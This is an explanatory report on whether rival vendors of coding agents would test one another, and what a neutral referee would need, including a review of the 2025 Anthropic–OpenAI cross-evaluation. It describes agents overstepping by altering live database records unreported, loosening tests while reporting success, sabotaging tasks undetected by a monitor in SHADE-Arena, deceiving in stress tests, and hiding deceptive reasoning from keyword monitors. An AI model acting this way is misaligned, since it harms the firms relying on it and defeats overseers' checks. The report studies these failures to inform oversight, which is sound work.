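# Neutral oversight of coding agents from competing vendors: whether rivals will check one another and what an independent referee would need

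## Coding agents, their vendors and the idea of a neutral check

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction from a person. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, in which 90% used one at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Several companies sell coding agents, and their customers overlap. The shares JetBrains gives for seven products add up to about 110% of developers, so some developers must use more than one. A company with hundreds of programmers is even more likely to use several.

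The vendors that sell coding agents mostly check their own products. Under neutral oversight, someone would check all the vendors' agents by the same rules, without favoring any of them. Whether rivals could do this for one another or an outside referee is needed depends on what there is to check, which is easiest to see in a concrete case.

A hypothetical firm runs a payment service from a single code base. Half of its programmers use a coding agent from vendor A, and the other half use one from vendor B. Each vendor also offers an AI reviewer that reads its own agent's proposed changes before they enter the code base. Gubitosa (2026), writing for the review company CodeRabbit, claims that real teams often review agent-written code with the function bundled into the tool that wrote it. CodeRabbit sells an alternative, so it benefits if the problem looks common.

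### One task, from instruction to merge

A programmer at the firm types "fix the failing tests in the refunds module". The request goes first to the harness, the software around an AI model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. The model only takes in and returns text, so it cannot open a file by itself.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI handles a programmer's request. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any instructions the project keeps on file, and finally the request itself. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists files. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the command,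 adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user, such as "I fixed the rounding error and the tests pass", instead of another tool request.

That closing message is the agent's own account of its work. The loop ends there whether or not the account is accurate.

Claude Code works in much the same way. Given the instruction "fix the failing tests", it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the programmer's machine. Such a log of one agent run is called a session record.

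To get the edits into the product, the agent or the programmer puts them on a branch, a separate line of the code, and opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main code base. Some agents do all of this unattended. The cloud agent in GitHub Copilot studies the code, writes a plan, makes the changes on a branch and prepares the pull request, according to the Japanese trade press (Mynavi News' *2026年注目のAIコーディングツールTOP5、総合1位はClaude Code* (2026)). If a reviewer approves, or if nobody requires a review, someone merges the change, which updates the refunds module.

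Agents' code is often merged without review by a second person. Amplifying, a research group that tracks agents' output on public GitHub, sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents for its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). It left out small personal projects and found a human reviewer other than the author on 44% of the pull requests. The report says that "most merged agent work still passes a human", but the 44% figure does not support this. People reviewed nearly everything from Copilot and Cursor, while most of the work from Codex and Cognition's Devin was merged without a second reviewer. These are public projects, and a payment firm may well be stricter with its private code.

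The task involves a platform and a customer as well as the model, the harness and the vendor. The platform, such as GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores the code base and handles the pull requests. The customer is the payment firm, which owns the code and bears the loss if refunds go wrong. A vendor can build its agent around a model it didn't train, and a harness can work with more than one model. Bolin notes, for example, that users can point Codex CLI at any model service that accepts the same kind of request.

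### Who sells the agents, and what else they sell

The five companies below sell the most widely used commercial agents in the JetBrains survey, excluding JetBrains' own. Each percentage is the share of developers who used that product at work.

| Company | Coding agents | Use, May–July 2026 | Model inside | Review and other roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 39% | Claude, which it trains | Optional side agent that flags missed issues |
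| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | 21% | A choice of several | Owns GitHub; sells Copilot code review |
| OpenAI | Codex | 16% | GPT models, which it trains | Code review inside Codex |
| SpaceX | Grok Build, formerly Cursor | 12% (as Cursor) | Grok, which it trains, and models from other companies | Security review of pull requests |
| Google | Antigravity, Jules, Gemini CLI | 6% (Antigravity) | Gemini, which it trains | Antigravity's agents also test and verify changes |

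There are many other coding agents. Amazon sells Kiro, according to QuickOnlineTips' *8 Best AI Tools for Coding* (2026). Cognition sells Devin and the Windsurf editor, and Replit sells an agent with hosting for the finished app. Meta has Muse Code and Mistral has Vibe Code; both companies also train models. OpenCode, an open-source agent with no large company behind it, reached 7% in the JetBrains survey. JetBrains itself sells an agent called Junie and makes code editors that can run several rivals' agents, so the best available usage figures come from a participant in the market.

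A vendor's role can also change. Cursor began as an independent editor, and developers chose it partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they ran, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. SpaceX's AI division had trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor's help and made it the default model in Grok Build, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The product still offers Anthropic's and Google's models, but a firm that had chosen Cursor for its independence now had a supplier that trains a competing model, though the firm had done nothing to cause the change.

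For most of the review functions in the table, the evidence is a product page or a release note. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, for example, lists Cursor's security review of pull requests among the September releases. A seller's announcement is enough to establish that customers can switch the review on, but not how many dangerous changes it catches or whether it is any stricter with other vendors' agents than with Cursor's own.

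### The change, the conduct and the claims

A checker at the payment firm could examine the code change, the agent's conduct while making it, or the vendor's claims about its model and safeguards. A pass on one does not establish that the others would pass.

Suppose vendor A's agent fixes the rounding error in four lines that any reviewer would approve. While working on the fix, it also ran a command against the live customer database to see what real refunds look like, and altered some records. The pull request shows none of this. The case is hypothetical, but existing tools leave room for it. Anthropic states that Claude Code can run any command the programmer could run, and that its undo function covers file edits but not actions on databases, outside services or live deployments. Codex has a comparable gap, because Codex CLI's restrictions on commands apply only to its own command tool,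 and tools that the customer connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. To learn what the agent did, somebody has to read the session record or a log kept by the database.

Good conduct can also produce a bad change. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company that sells a tool for managing agent sessions, opens with a case many programmers will recognise. An agent is given a failing test to fix, changes a function, runs the test and reports success. The edited files show that it also loosened the check that had caught the bug. A monitor looking for forbidden commands would not flag this session, since the agent only edited project files and ran tests, as the programmer had asked. The fault is in the code, and a reviewer finds it by reading the change to the test.

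The session record also has limits. Codex returns the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The payment firm can see which commands the agent ran and a summary of why, but it cannot read the full reasoning, even though the record is stored on its own machine.

Vendors' claims are different in kind because they cover every customer and every session, including future ones. Even if vendor B publishes an accurate score for its model on a set of programming tasks, that score doesn't establish how well an agent built around the model will do at the payment firm. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test in which one model ran in eight different harnesses on the same 25 tasks, with success rates from 68% (17 tasks) to 88% (22 tasks). The test is too small to put much weight on the exact size of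 the gap, but it is enough to show the problem.

A period without incidents also doesn't show that a check works. Claude Code has a permission mode called Auto, in which, Anthropic says, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into risky and harmless) reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. If the payment firm goes three months without an incident, the classifier may have worked well, or the agent may never have tried anything risky. To test the classifier, someone has to deliberately provoke risky actions and count how many get through.

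When a coding agent's vendor does not train the model, two companies are responsible for the claims made about the agent. A programmer who runs Claude inside Grok Build relies on Anthropic for the model's behaviour and on SpaceX for the harness and its permissions. Much of the published testing concerns the companies that train models and provides little information about how any particular agent works in a customer's code.

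### Who could do the checking

The first candidate is a rival vendor. The payment firm could have A's reviewer read B's pull requests and B's reviewer read A's. This is technically easier than it sounds, because one vendor's software can already load at least part of another's session record. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) describes commands in Grok Build that reopen past sessions from Claude Code and Codex. A rival also has good models and people who know how agents go wrong. But it has a conflict of interest, since every fault it reports gives the other vendor's customers a reason to switch to it.

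The second candidate is a platform or a specialist review company. Either can see pull requests from both agents in one place, and Gubitosa argues for a review layer that applies one written standard to every change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. He concedes that it cannot enforce rules the team never wrote down. It also checks only pull requests, so on its own it would miss the altered database.

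These companies also have a stake in the market. GitHub hosts Claude and Codex alongside its own Copilot, as Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* describes, and it also sells code review. CodeRabbit writes code as well as reviewing it. Amplifying counted 6,544 public pull requests that CodeRabbit's software opened between late May and 11 October 2026. Among 519 automatic fixes, 81 followed up work that credited agents such as Claude, Cursor or Codex. A company that sells both reviews and fixes benefits from finding faults, though it has no obvious reason to prefer finding them in one vendor's work over another's. GitHub's interest is clearer, because Copilot competes with Claude and Codex.

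The third candidate is an independent body that sells no coding agent, trains no competing model and isn't owned by anyone who does. It might be a non-profit testing group, an audit firm or a public agency. It acts as the referee when it runs the checks or vouches for checks that others run. The oversight layer is the software and procedures that record, review or block what agents do, applied in the same way to agents from different vendors. A firm can install an oversight layer without having a referee. It would then know that both agents had passed through the same software, but it would still have to trust whoever wrote the rules.

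Any seller in this market can call itself neutral, so the word needs a stricter meaning. A check is neutral if the rules are the same for every vendor, whoever applies them has no stake in which vendor wins, and no vendor can stop the check.

Rules that treat vendors equally are harder to write than they seem. Gubitosa rightly says that consistency means applying one baseline, not making identical comments on every pull request. But a single baseline can still favor one vendor. If the checker must flag suspicious reasoning in the session record, a vendor that leaves more of its reasoning readable will face more scrutiny, and one that encrypts its reasoning will benefit. A fair rule has to specify what each vendor must hand over before it defines what counts as a fault.

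Under the condition about stakes, neither A nor B can be the final judge of the other, though either could supply findings for somebody else to confirm. The condition also counts against GitHub as long as it sells Copilot. CodeRabbit comes closer to meeting it, subject to the reservation about repairs.

A candidate can meet the first two conditions and still fail the last. A review company with no agent of its own may still run its reviewer on a model rented from A, and A can end the contract. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to cut Cursor off from its models on 12 November 2026, then granted a temporary extension with no end date. An independent body would also depend on the vendors for some of its access. The payment firm can share its own pull requests and session records without asking either vendor, but the body needs permission from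 A and B to look inside the model or see how the safeguards perform across all customers. So far, nothing in the arrangement gives them a reason to grant it.

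## What a vendor gains and loses by testing a rival

Vendor A can start testing vendor B's agent without special access. It can buy a subscription, give the agent a few hundred tasks in a dummy payment service, and count how often the agent touches a database it should have left alone. It is less clear whether A would spend the money or publish what it found.

### A simple payoff model

Let p be the chance that A's tests turn up a serious fault in B's agent, and let c be the cost of the tests. If A publishes the fault, it wins custom from B worth g. It also bears two losses. The first, s, arises because customers who read that B's agent altered live refund records may decide that no coding agent should go near refunds, A's included. A's agent may even have the same fault, in which case the report tells people where to look. The second loss, r, is the cost of whatever B does in return. A's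 expected payoff from testing and publishing is

p(g − s − r) − c

The cost c stands outside the brackets because A pays it even if it finds nothing.

The same test is worth ph − c to the public, where h is the harm customers avoid once they know about the fault. The custom g drops out because A's gain is B's loss. Leaving out s and r is more of a simplification. Customers who trust coding agents less after seeing a real fault are better informed, but they may overreact and give up tools that would have served them well.

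The numbers in this table are invented. The last row covers a private exchange, in which A and B test each other's agents and share their findings with each other. Each finding is worth v to the vendor that can then fix its product.

| Case (invented numbers; p = 0.3 and c = 1 throughout) | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests and publishes; g = 10, s = 6, r = 3 | 0.3 × (10 − 6 − 3) − 1 | −0.7 |
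| Value of that test to the public; h = 50 | 0.3 × 50 − 1 | 14 |
| A tests and publishes; s falls to 1 | 0.3 × (10 − 1 − 3) − 1 | 0.8 |
| A and B exchange findings privately; v = 5 | 0.3 × 5 − 1 | 0.5 |

When s is 6, A doesn't test, although the public would benefit if it did. Publishing a fault gains A only 1, which is what the tests cost, so A would just break even if it were certain to find one. Testing in order to publish becomes worthwhile for A once s drops below about 3.7.

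The 14 follows directly from setting h at 50, so the size of the gap is arbitrary. There is still reason to expect some gap, because the harm from a bad coding agent falls mostly on firms like the payment company and on the people waiting for refunds, while A gets only the part of the benefit of testing that reaches it as new sales.

### Skill, motive and a name for candour

The first row may be too pessimistic, because rival vendors have the skill to test each other's agents and already have test suites they could use. If that doubles p to 0.6 and halves c to 0.5, the payoff rises from −0.7 to 0.1. This objection is strongest for cheap tests that look for faults A already checks for in its own agent.

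Rivals also have a motive to test one another, which is g in the formula. It should be strongest for a small vendor, which has many customers to win and few to lose if trust in coding agents in general falls. Public testing should therefore come more from newcomers than from market leaders. But many newcomers build their agents on a leader's model, so r can be very high for them.

Customers might also reward candour by preferring to buy from a vendor that publishes faults, including ones it shares. With the first row's numbers, that preference would have to be worth a little over 2.3 per published fault for testing to benefit the vendor. A bank choosing a supplier for ten years could value candour that much. But buyers know that A profits from B's embarrassment, so they may discount whatever A reports. If they discount it by half, g falls to 5 and the payoff to −2.2. Customers also have trouble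 telling whether a vendor is candid, because one that publishes nothing about its rivals may have tested them and found nothing, found something and kept it quiet, or never tested them.

### Selective testing and free-riding

A can improve its payoff by choosing what to look for. Suppose both agents sometimes loosen a test to make it pass, but only B's agent writes to folders that the programmer has put off limits. A will test for the folder problem and can publish an accurate report at little risk to itself, which is the s = 1 case in the table. The loosened tests go unreported. They are the worse problem for a payment firm that runs both agents, because switching from one vendor to the other would not help.

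Selection can also happen after the tests, when A decides what to publish. The formula assumes that A publishes every fault it finds. But if r rises to 5, A loses 1 more than it gains by publishing a fault, so it does better to withhold the result. Customers can therefore make good use of a rival's published finding, especially if they can reproduce it, but they can't infer much when a rival publishes nothing.

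With more than two vendors, competitors can also free-ride on A's tests. If the customers who leave B spread evenly over four competitors, A wins 2.5 instead of 10, and its payoff drops to −2.95. The other three competitors win 2.5 each without paying for the tests or annoying B. Each of them would rather somebody else did the testing, so it is quite possible that nobody does.

### How a vendor could retaliate

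B's mildest response would be to test A's agent in return. Some vendors could retaliate more severely, because they supply the models in their competitors' products. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) describe the case of Windsurf, then an independent coding agent that ran on Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, though it never completed the purchase. Less than a month after the report, Anthropic told Windsurf that its direct access to Claude models would end within five days. Some frustrated users moved to competing products. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

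Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic was selling its own coding agent by then, so it had a second reason to drop a competitor. They also cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had restricted xAI's use of its models through Cursor, an Anthropic customer. Neither dispute, as they describe it, began with a published test. The two cases show that a supplier can act against a rival within days, but we can only guess how likely it would be to do so over a critical report.

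Their remedy is a neutrality rule that would forbid model providers from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. Such a rule would lower r for a vendor that tests its own supplier. But it would protect testers only partly, because the proposal makes an exception for security risks, and a provider could classify a tester who probes its safeguards as one.

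Shareholdings further complicate the calculation. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI. If Google published a damaging fault in Claude Code, it would win some customers for Antigravity but reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic. That loss is part of s, and Google would bear it whether or not its own agent had the fault.

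### Quiet exchange and mutual leniency

A private exchange avoids most of these losses. Customers don't hear about the fault, so A gains no customers, but trust in coding agents doesn't fall and B has no reason to retaliate. Each vendor spends 1 on its tests and has a 0.3 chance of receiving a finding worth 5, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If B fixes the fault, the public gets only part of the benefit, because customers whose records the agent has already altered don't learn that they should check them. If B decides not to fix it, nobody outside the two companies knows about the fault.

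The exchange has its own free-rider problem. If A skips its tests and B does not, A still receives B's findings and gains 1.5 instead of 0.5. Repeating the exchange can solve this. Suppose B stops sharing for good once it catches A shirking. A then chooses between 1.5 now and 0.5 in every round, and it does at least as well by testing honestly if it values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Large vendors that expect to be in business for years should easily meet that condition.

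But B first has to catch A skipping the tests. A diligent tester finds nothing in 70% of rounds and has about a 17% chance of finding nothing in five rounds running. B cannot distinguish that from a partner who never ran the tests. To address this, the vendors could hand over full session records of the tests, including the uneventful ones, or plant known faults to see whether the other side reports them, but both measures add to c.

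Repeated dealing can also keep vendors silent about each other's faults. Suppose s is 1, the favorable case, and B retaliates by testing A just as hard and publishing the results. Suppose also that every customer one vendor loses goes to the other, and that each published fault lowers trust in both.

| What the two vendors do (invented numbers) | A's payoff per round |
| --- | --- |
| A publishes, B does not respond | 0.3 × (10 − 1) − 1 = 1.7 |
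| Neither tests | 0 |
| Both test and publish | 0.3 × (10 − 10 − 2) − 1 = −1.6 |
| B publishes, A does not respond | 0.3 × (−10 − 1) = −3.3 |

In any single round, A does better by publishing, whatever B does. But if both publish round after round, each ends up worse off than if neither had. A vendor that expects the other to respond in kind will therefore leave it alone, as long as it values the next round at least slightly more than half as much as the present one. On these numbers, this mutual leniency is easier to sustain than honest private testing. It is also easier to police, because a vendor can spot a published attack at once but not a half-hearted private test.

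Mutual leniency should break down as the number of vendors grows, since a single newcomer with little to lose can end it. Many companies sell coding agents, but the supply of models behind them is much more concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in the industry, that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If mutual leniency develops anywhere, it is most likely among those three.

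### What the vendors' contracts allow

A vendor that tests a rival as an ordinary customer must accept the rival's terms of service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer what Anthropic sells, and from helping anyone else do so. On a plain reading, a vendor may run Claude Code on 200 tasks and publish the score. It is less clear whether the vendor may then use the failures to improve its own agent, as it surely would, because the tests would have contributed to a competing product.

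Software licences sometimes forbid customers to publish performance tests. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such ban in their clauses on use, confidentiality or publicity, and they give customers ownership of the outputs. However, Anthropic could still hinder a critic, because it can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice and can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the rule on competing products.

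The rules for individuals are stricter. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A report that Claude deleted someone's files would harm Anthropic's reputation even if it were true. The clause may not have been meant for honest testers, but someone testing on a personal Claude Pro subscription has less protection than a business. The same terms generally forbid automated use without an API key, which rules out large-scale testing.

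OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in a copy from June 2026, similarly bar customers from using output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. They also bar customers from trying to extract the model. The fuller Services Agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 also forbids customers to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations, which matters more to a tester than the rule on competing models. To find out whether a safeguard holds, A has to try to get past it, and if A succeeds, A has broken the contract. The agreement normally spares each side from paying for the other's lost profits, but a customer that breaches these restrictions loses that protection. The contract therefore raises r most for tests of safeguards, which are the tests customers most need.

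The agreement's publicity clause may also be an obstacle, because neither party may make a public statement about their relationship without written permission. The clause doesn't mention benchmarks and probably wouldn't cover a report that gives only test results, but it might cover one that explains how the tester got access.

A vendor that tests a rival's model may also reveal its test suite to that rival. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, allow the company to retain and review the inputs and outputs of certain designated models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep no data. Anthropic can also reserve some capabilities for optional access programs that it may suspend or close, so an outsider might need permission to test the very features that worry people.

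The rival's permission would settle nearly all of this, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models by agreement in 2025. But the rival can also refuse, limit what the tester looks at, or make its consent depend on the results.

### What competition law lets rivals share

If A and B agree to exchange findings, competition law applies to their agreement. The main US provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In 2000, the DOJ and FTC issued guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that these included a safety zone for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of each affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The safety zone would probably not have helped the largest vendors anyway,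 because Anthropic and OpenAI together take 67% of business spending on access to models, according to Menlo.

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comments on replacement guidance. They had not issued any by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance.

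Most of the argument in between concerned a coordinated slowdown in AI development, a much larger matter than exchanging bug reports. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow such a slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. A coordinated slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the existing statute on joint research protects it only partially. At least one lawsuit already alleges that leading developers coordinated to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

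Exchanging technical findings carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* summarizes what current and former officials said in September. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of any exemption. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any AI company with a specific concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans.

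For coding agents, this would probably let A send B the record of the session in which B's agent overwrote the refunds database, the instructions that triggered the error, and a suggested fix. A should not ask which of B's customers were affected, or what B plans to charge for the next version. Timing is harder, because A needs to know when the repair will ship if it wants to delay publication until then, and Mondaq lists release timing among the subjects close to the limit of what rivals may share. Asking for the date of one repair seems defensible, but asking for B's wider release plans does not, though no agency has said where the limit falls for coding agents.

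Joint standards are riskier than reports of individual faults. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's product clears it. If A and B agreed on a test that every coding agent should pass, and the test happened to suit their own harnesses, a smaller vendor could reasonably complain that they had shut it out.

Vendors that want more certainty can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the exchange. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But guidance and letters describe only how the agencies will use their own discretion. State enforcers and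 private litigants can still sue, and courts may find the agencies' view persuasive but don't have to follow it.

A promise between A and B never to publish each other's faults would be much harder to defend, because it would deny customers information they need to choose between the two products. But the vendors can be lenient with each other without a promise. If each stays quiet because it expects the other to retaliate, there is no agreement for a court to find, and Section 1 does not apply.

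## What AI companies have tested in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested how each other's models behave when a user asks for something harmful, or when lying would help the models finish a task. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's account. OpenAI's account (OpenAI, 2025) calls the exercise the first major one of its kind between two AI labs.

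### How the exercise worked

The companies agreed to the exercise in early summer, and Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July. Each company ran its in-house tests on models that the other already sold, and on its own models for comparison. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

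The testers reached the models through the public API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because the filters would have blocked many of the test requests. An ordinary customer could not have arranged this, and might see less of the bad behaviour with all the filters on.

Before publishing, the two companies showed each other their results to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

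### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

For Anthropic's most labor-intensive test, researchers wrote 250 starting scenarios. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals then played the user and invented the surroundings in conversations with the model under test. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

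A Claude grader might favor Claude's answers. Anthropic hid the models' names from the grader, but a model occasionally named itself, and the grader might have recognized a familiar style. Even with any such bias, o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help with making drugs or writing spyware after only a simple request.

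In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times, choosing for itself what to try. This time o3 showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models, so it looked safer than Claude in only some of Anthropic's tests.

SHADE-Arena is the most relevant test for overseeing coding agents. It gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and the model succeeds if it completes both without a second model, the monitor, noticing the sabotage. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues concede that this makes Claude the much greater risk in absolute terms. They attribute most of the gap to Anthropic's test software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns and so made them less capable in general. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the test doesn't show how good o3 would be at sabotage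 with software that suited it.

Anthropic had a similar problem in its simulated conversations, where it ran OpenAI's models in a text-only setup built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to be using a tool and then stopping before they did. A coding agent does nearly all its work through tools, so a rival that tests it in an unfamiliar harness could mistake tool errors for dishonesty. The rival could also miss a tendency to misbehave because the agent fails before it has the chance.

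### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI's tests included 13 simulated settings in which a model acts as an agent and has a reason to deceive someone. OpenAI designed them with Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models. In one, the agent receives an impossible software task, and the test checks whether it submits a pull request that falsely claims success. In another, the agent has a motive to plant subtle bugs in a script it is rewriting.

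OpenAI ran each of 13 artificial settings 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least often, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did noticeably worse. A hundred runs measure behaviour in one setting fairly well, since a model that never cheats in 100 runs probably has a true rate below 3% there. But OpenAI designed the settings to put the models under stress, so the results can't establish how often an agent lies about its work at a payment firm. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour.

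OpenAI had developed almost all of these settings by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had built a separate set of blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Tests made this way should if anything be hardest on the tester's own models, even though a company might be expected to pick tests that its rival will fail. However, they can miss faults that only the rival's models have.

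The jailbreak test shows how a grader can be unintentionally unfair to a rival. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did it in the past. An automatic grader scored the answers, and Claude did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini.

When OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves, they concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful screening criteria that apply equally to everyone, which the grader marked as a failure because it wasn't a blunt refusal. Claude gave such answers more often, so it lost more points. Some of the difference was real, since Claude was easier to fool with questions about the past than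 o3.

OpenAI also published results that favored Claude. When a user pushed a model to break its standing instructions, both Claude models resisted slightly better than o3. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and got more right, but they also made up more answers.

The exchange was less symmetrical than the matching reports suggest, because OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning while Anthropic had to leave out tests that depended on OpenAI's hidden reasoning. With this access, OpenAI found that when o3 planned to lie, its reasoning usually stated this openly, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even as it deceived. A monitor that searches session records for suspicious phrases would therefore catch o3 more easily than Opus 4.

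### What the tests left out

Neither company tested the other's coding products. Bowman and colleagues state that they studied OpenAI's models, not the products built on them, and that OpenAI accessed Claude through the API, not through Claude Code. The exercise therefore could not show whether Codex stays within the folders it may edit, or whether Claude Code blocks a dangerous database command. The companies did not examine customers' session records, training data, or unreleased models.

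VentureBeat presented the exercise as a way to help businesses choose a model. Both companies had warned against using the results for exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

The results are also out of date, so how o3 or Opus 4 behaved is a poor basis for choosing a coding agent today. Before the reports came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. By December 2026, OpenAI was offering its GPT-6 models even through SpaceX's coding agent, after dropping a plan to cut it off, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

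### The second round that may not have happened

The two companies discussed another round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September, citing one unnamed person. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese press summary, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both companies promised not to keep the other's data. It was unclear whether they had concluded the agreement, and neither commented.

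Other outlets differed on whether the talks had ended. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but it relied on another outlet's summary of the reporting. The evidence that the deal collapsed is therefore weak.

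One web search and three news searches, one of them aimed at October 2026 onward, found no signed agreement and no second round of testing. The searches did not cover research papers or system cards (the documents companies publish about new models), where smaller comparisons with a rival's model would be more likely to appear. They would also have missed any faults that vendors reported to each other privately.

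In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He did not mention the companies testing one another's models. In November, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models.

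Sharing test tools takes less coordination than a joint exercise. At the time of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic was already releasing SHADE-Arena, its blackmail scenarios and related materials for others to use. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organizing and often require experience with the other company's models. They thought open release would scale better. An outside referee could use the same tools on every vendor's models, though it would have to check that a test built for Claude is fair to other models.

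### From rival testers to outside evaluators

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who helped to arrange the exercise, wanted it to become normal practice. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reports that Zaremba thinks such collaboration matters more as AI enters a "consequential" stage of development. Anthropic's report contains the best argument for his position, which is that no single team can explore every way to design a test scenario, so a rival with different habits may try something the developer never thought of.

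In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that SpaceX's AI business, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He admitted that his competitors had not accepted. His plan would cover unreleased models, which the OpenAI–Anthropic terms excluded, so rivals could warn a developer about problems before release.

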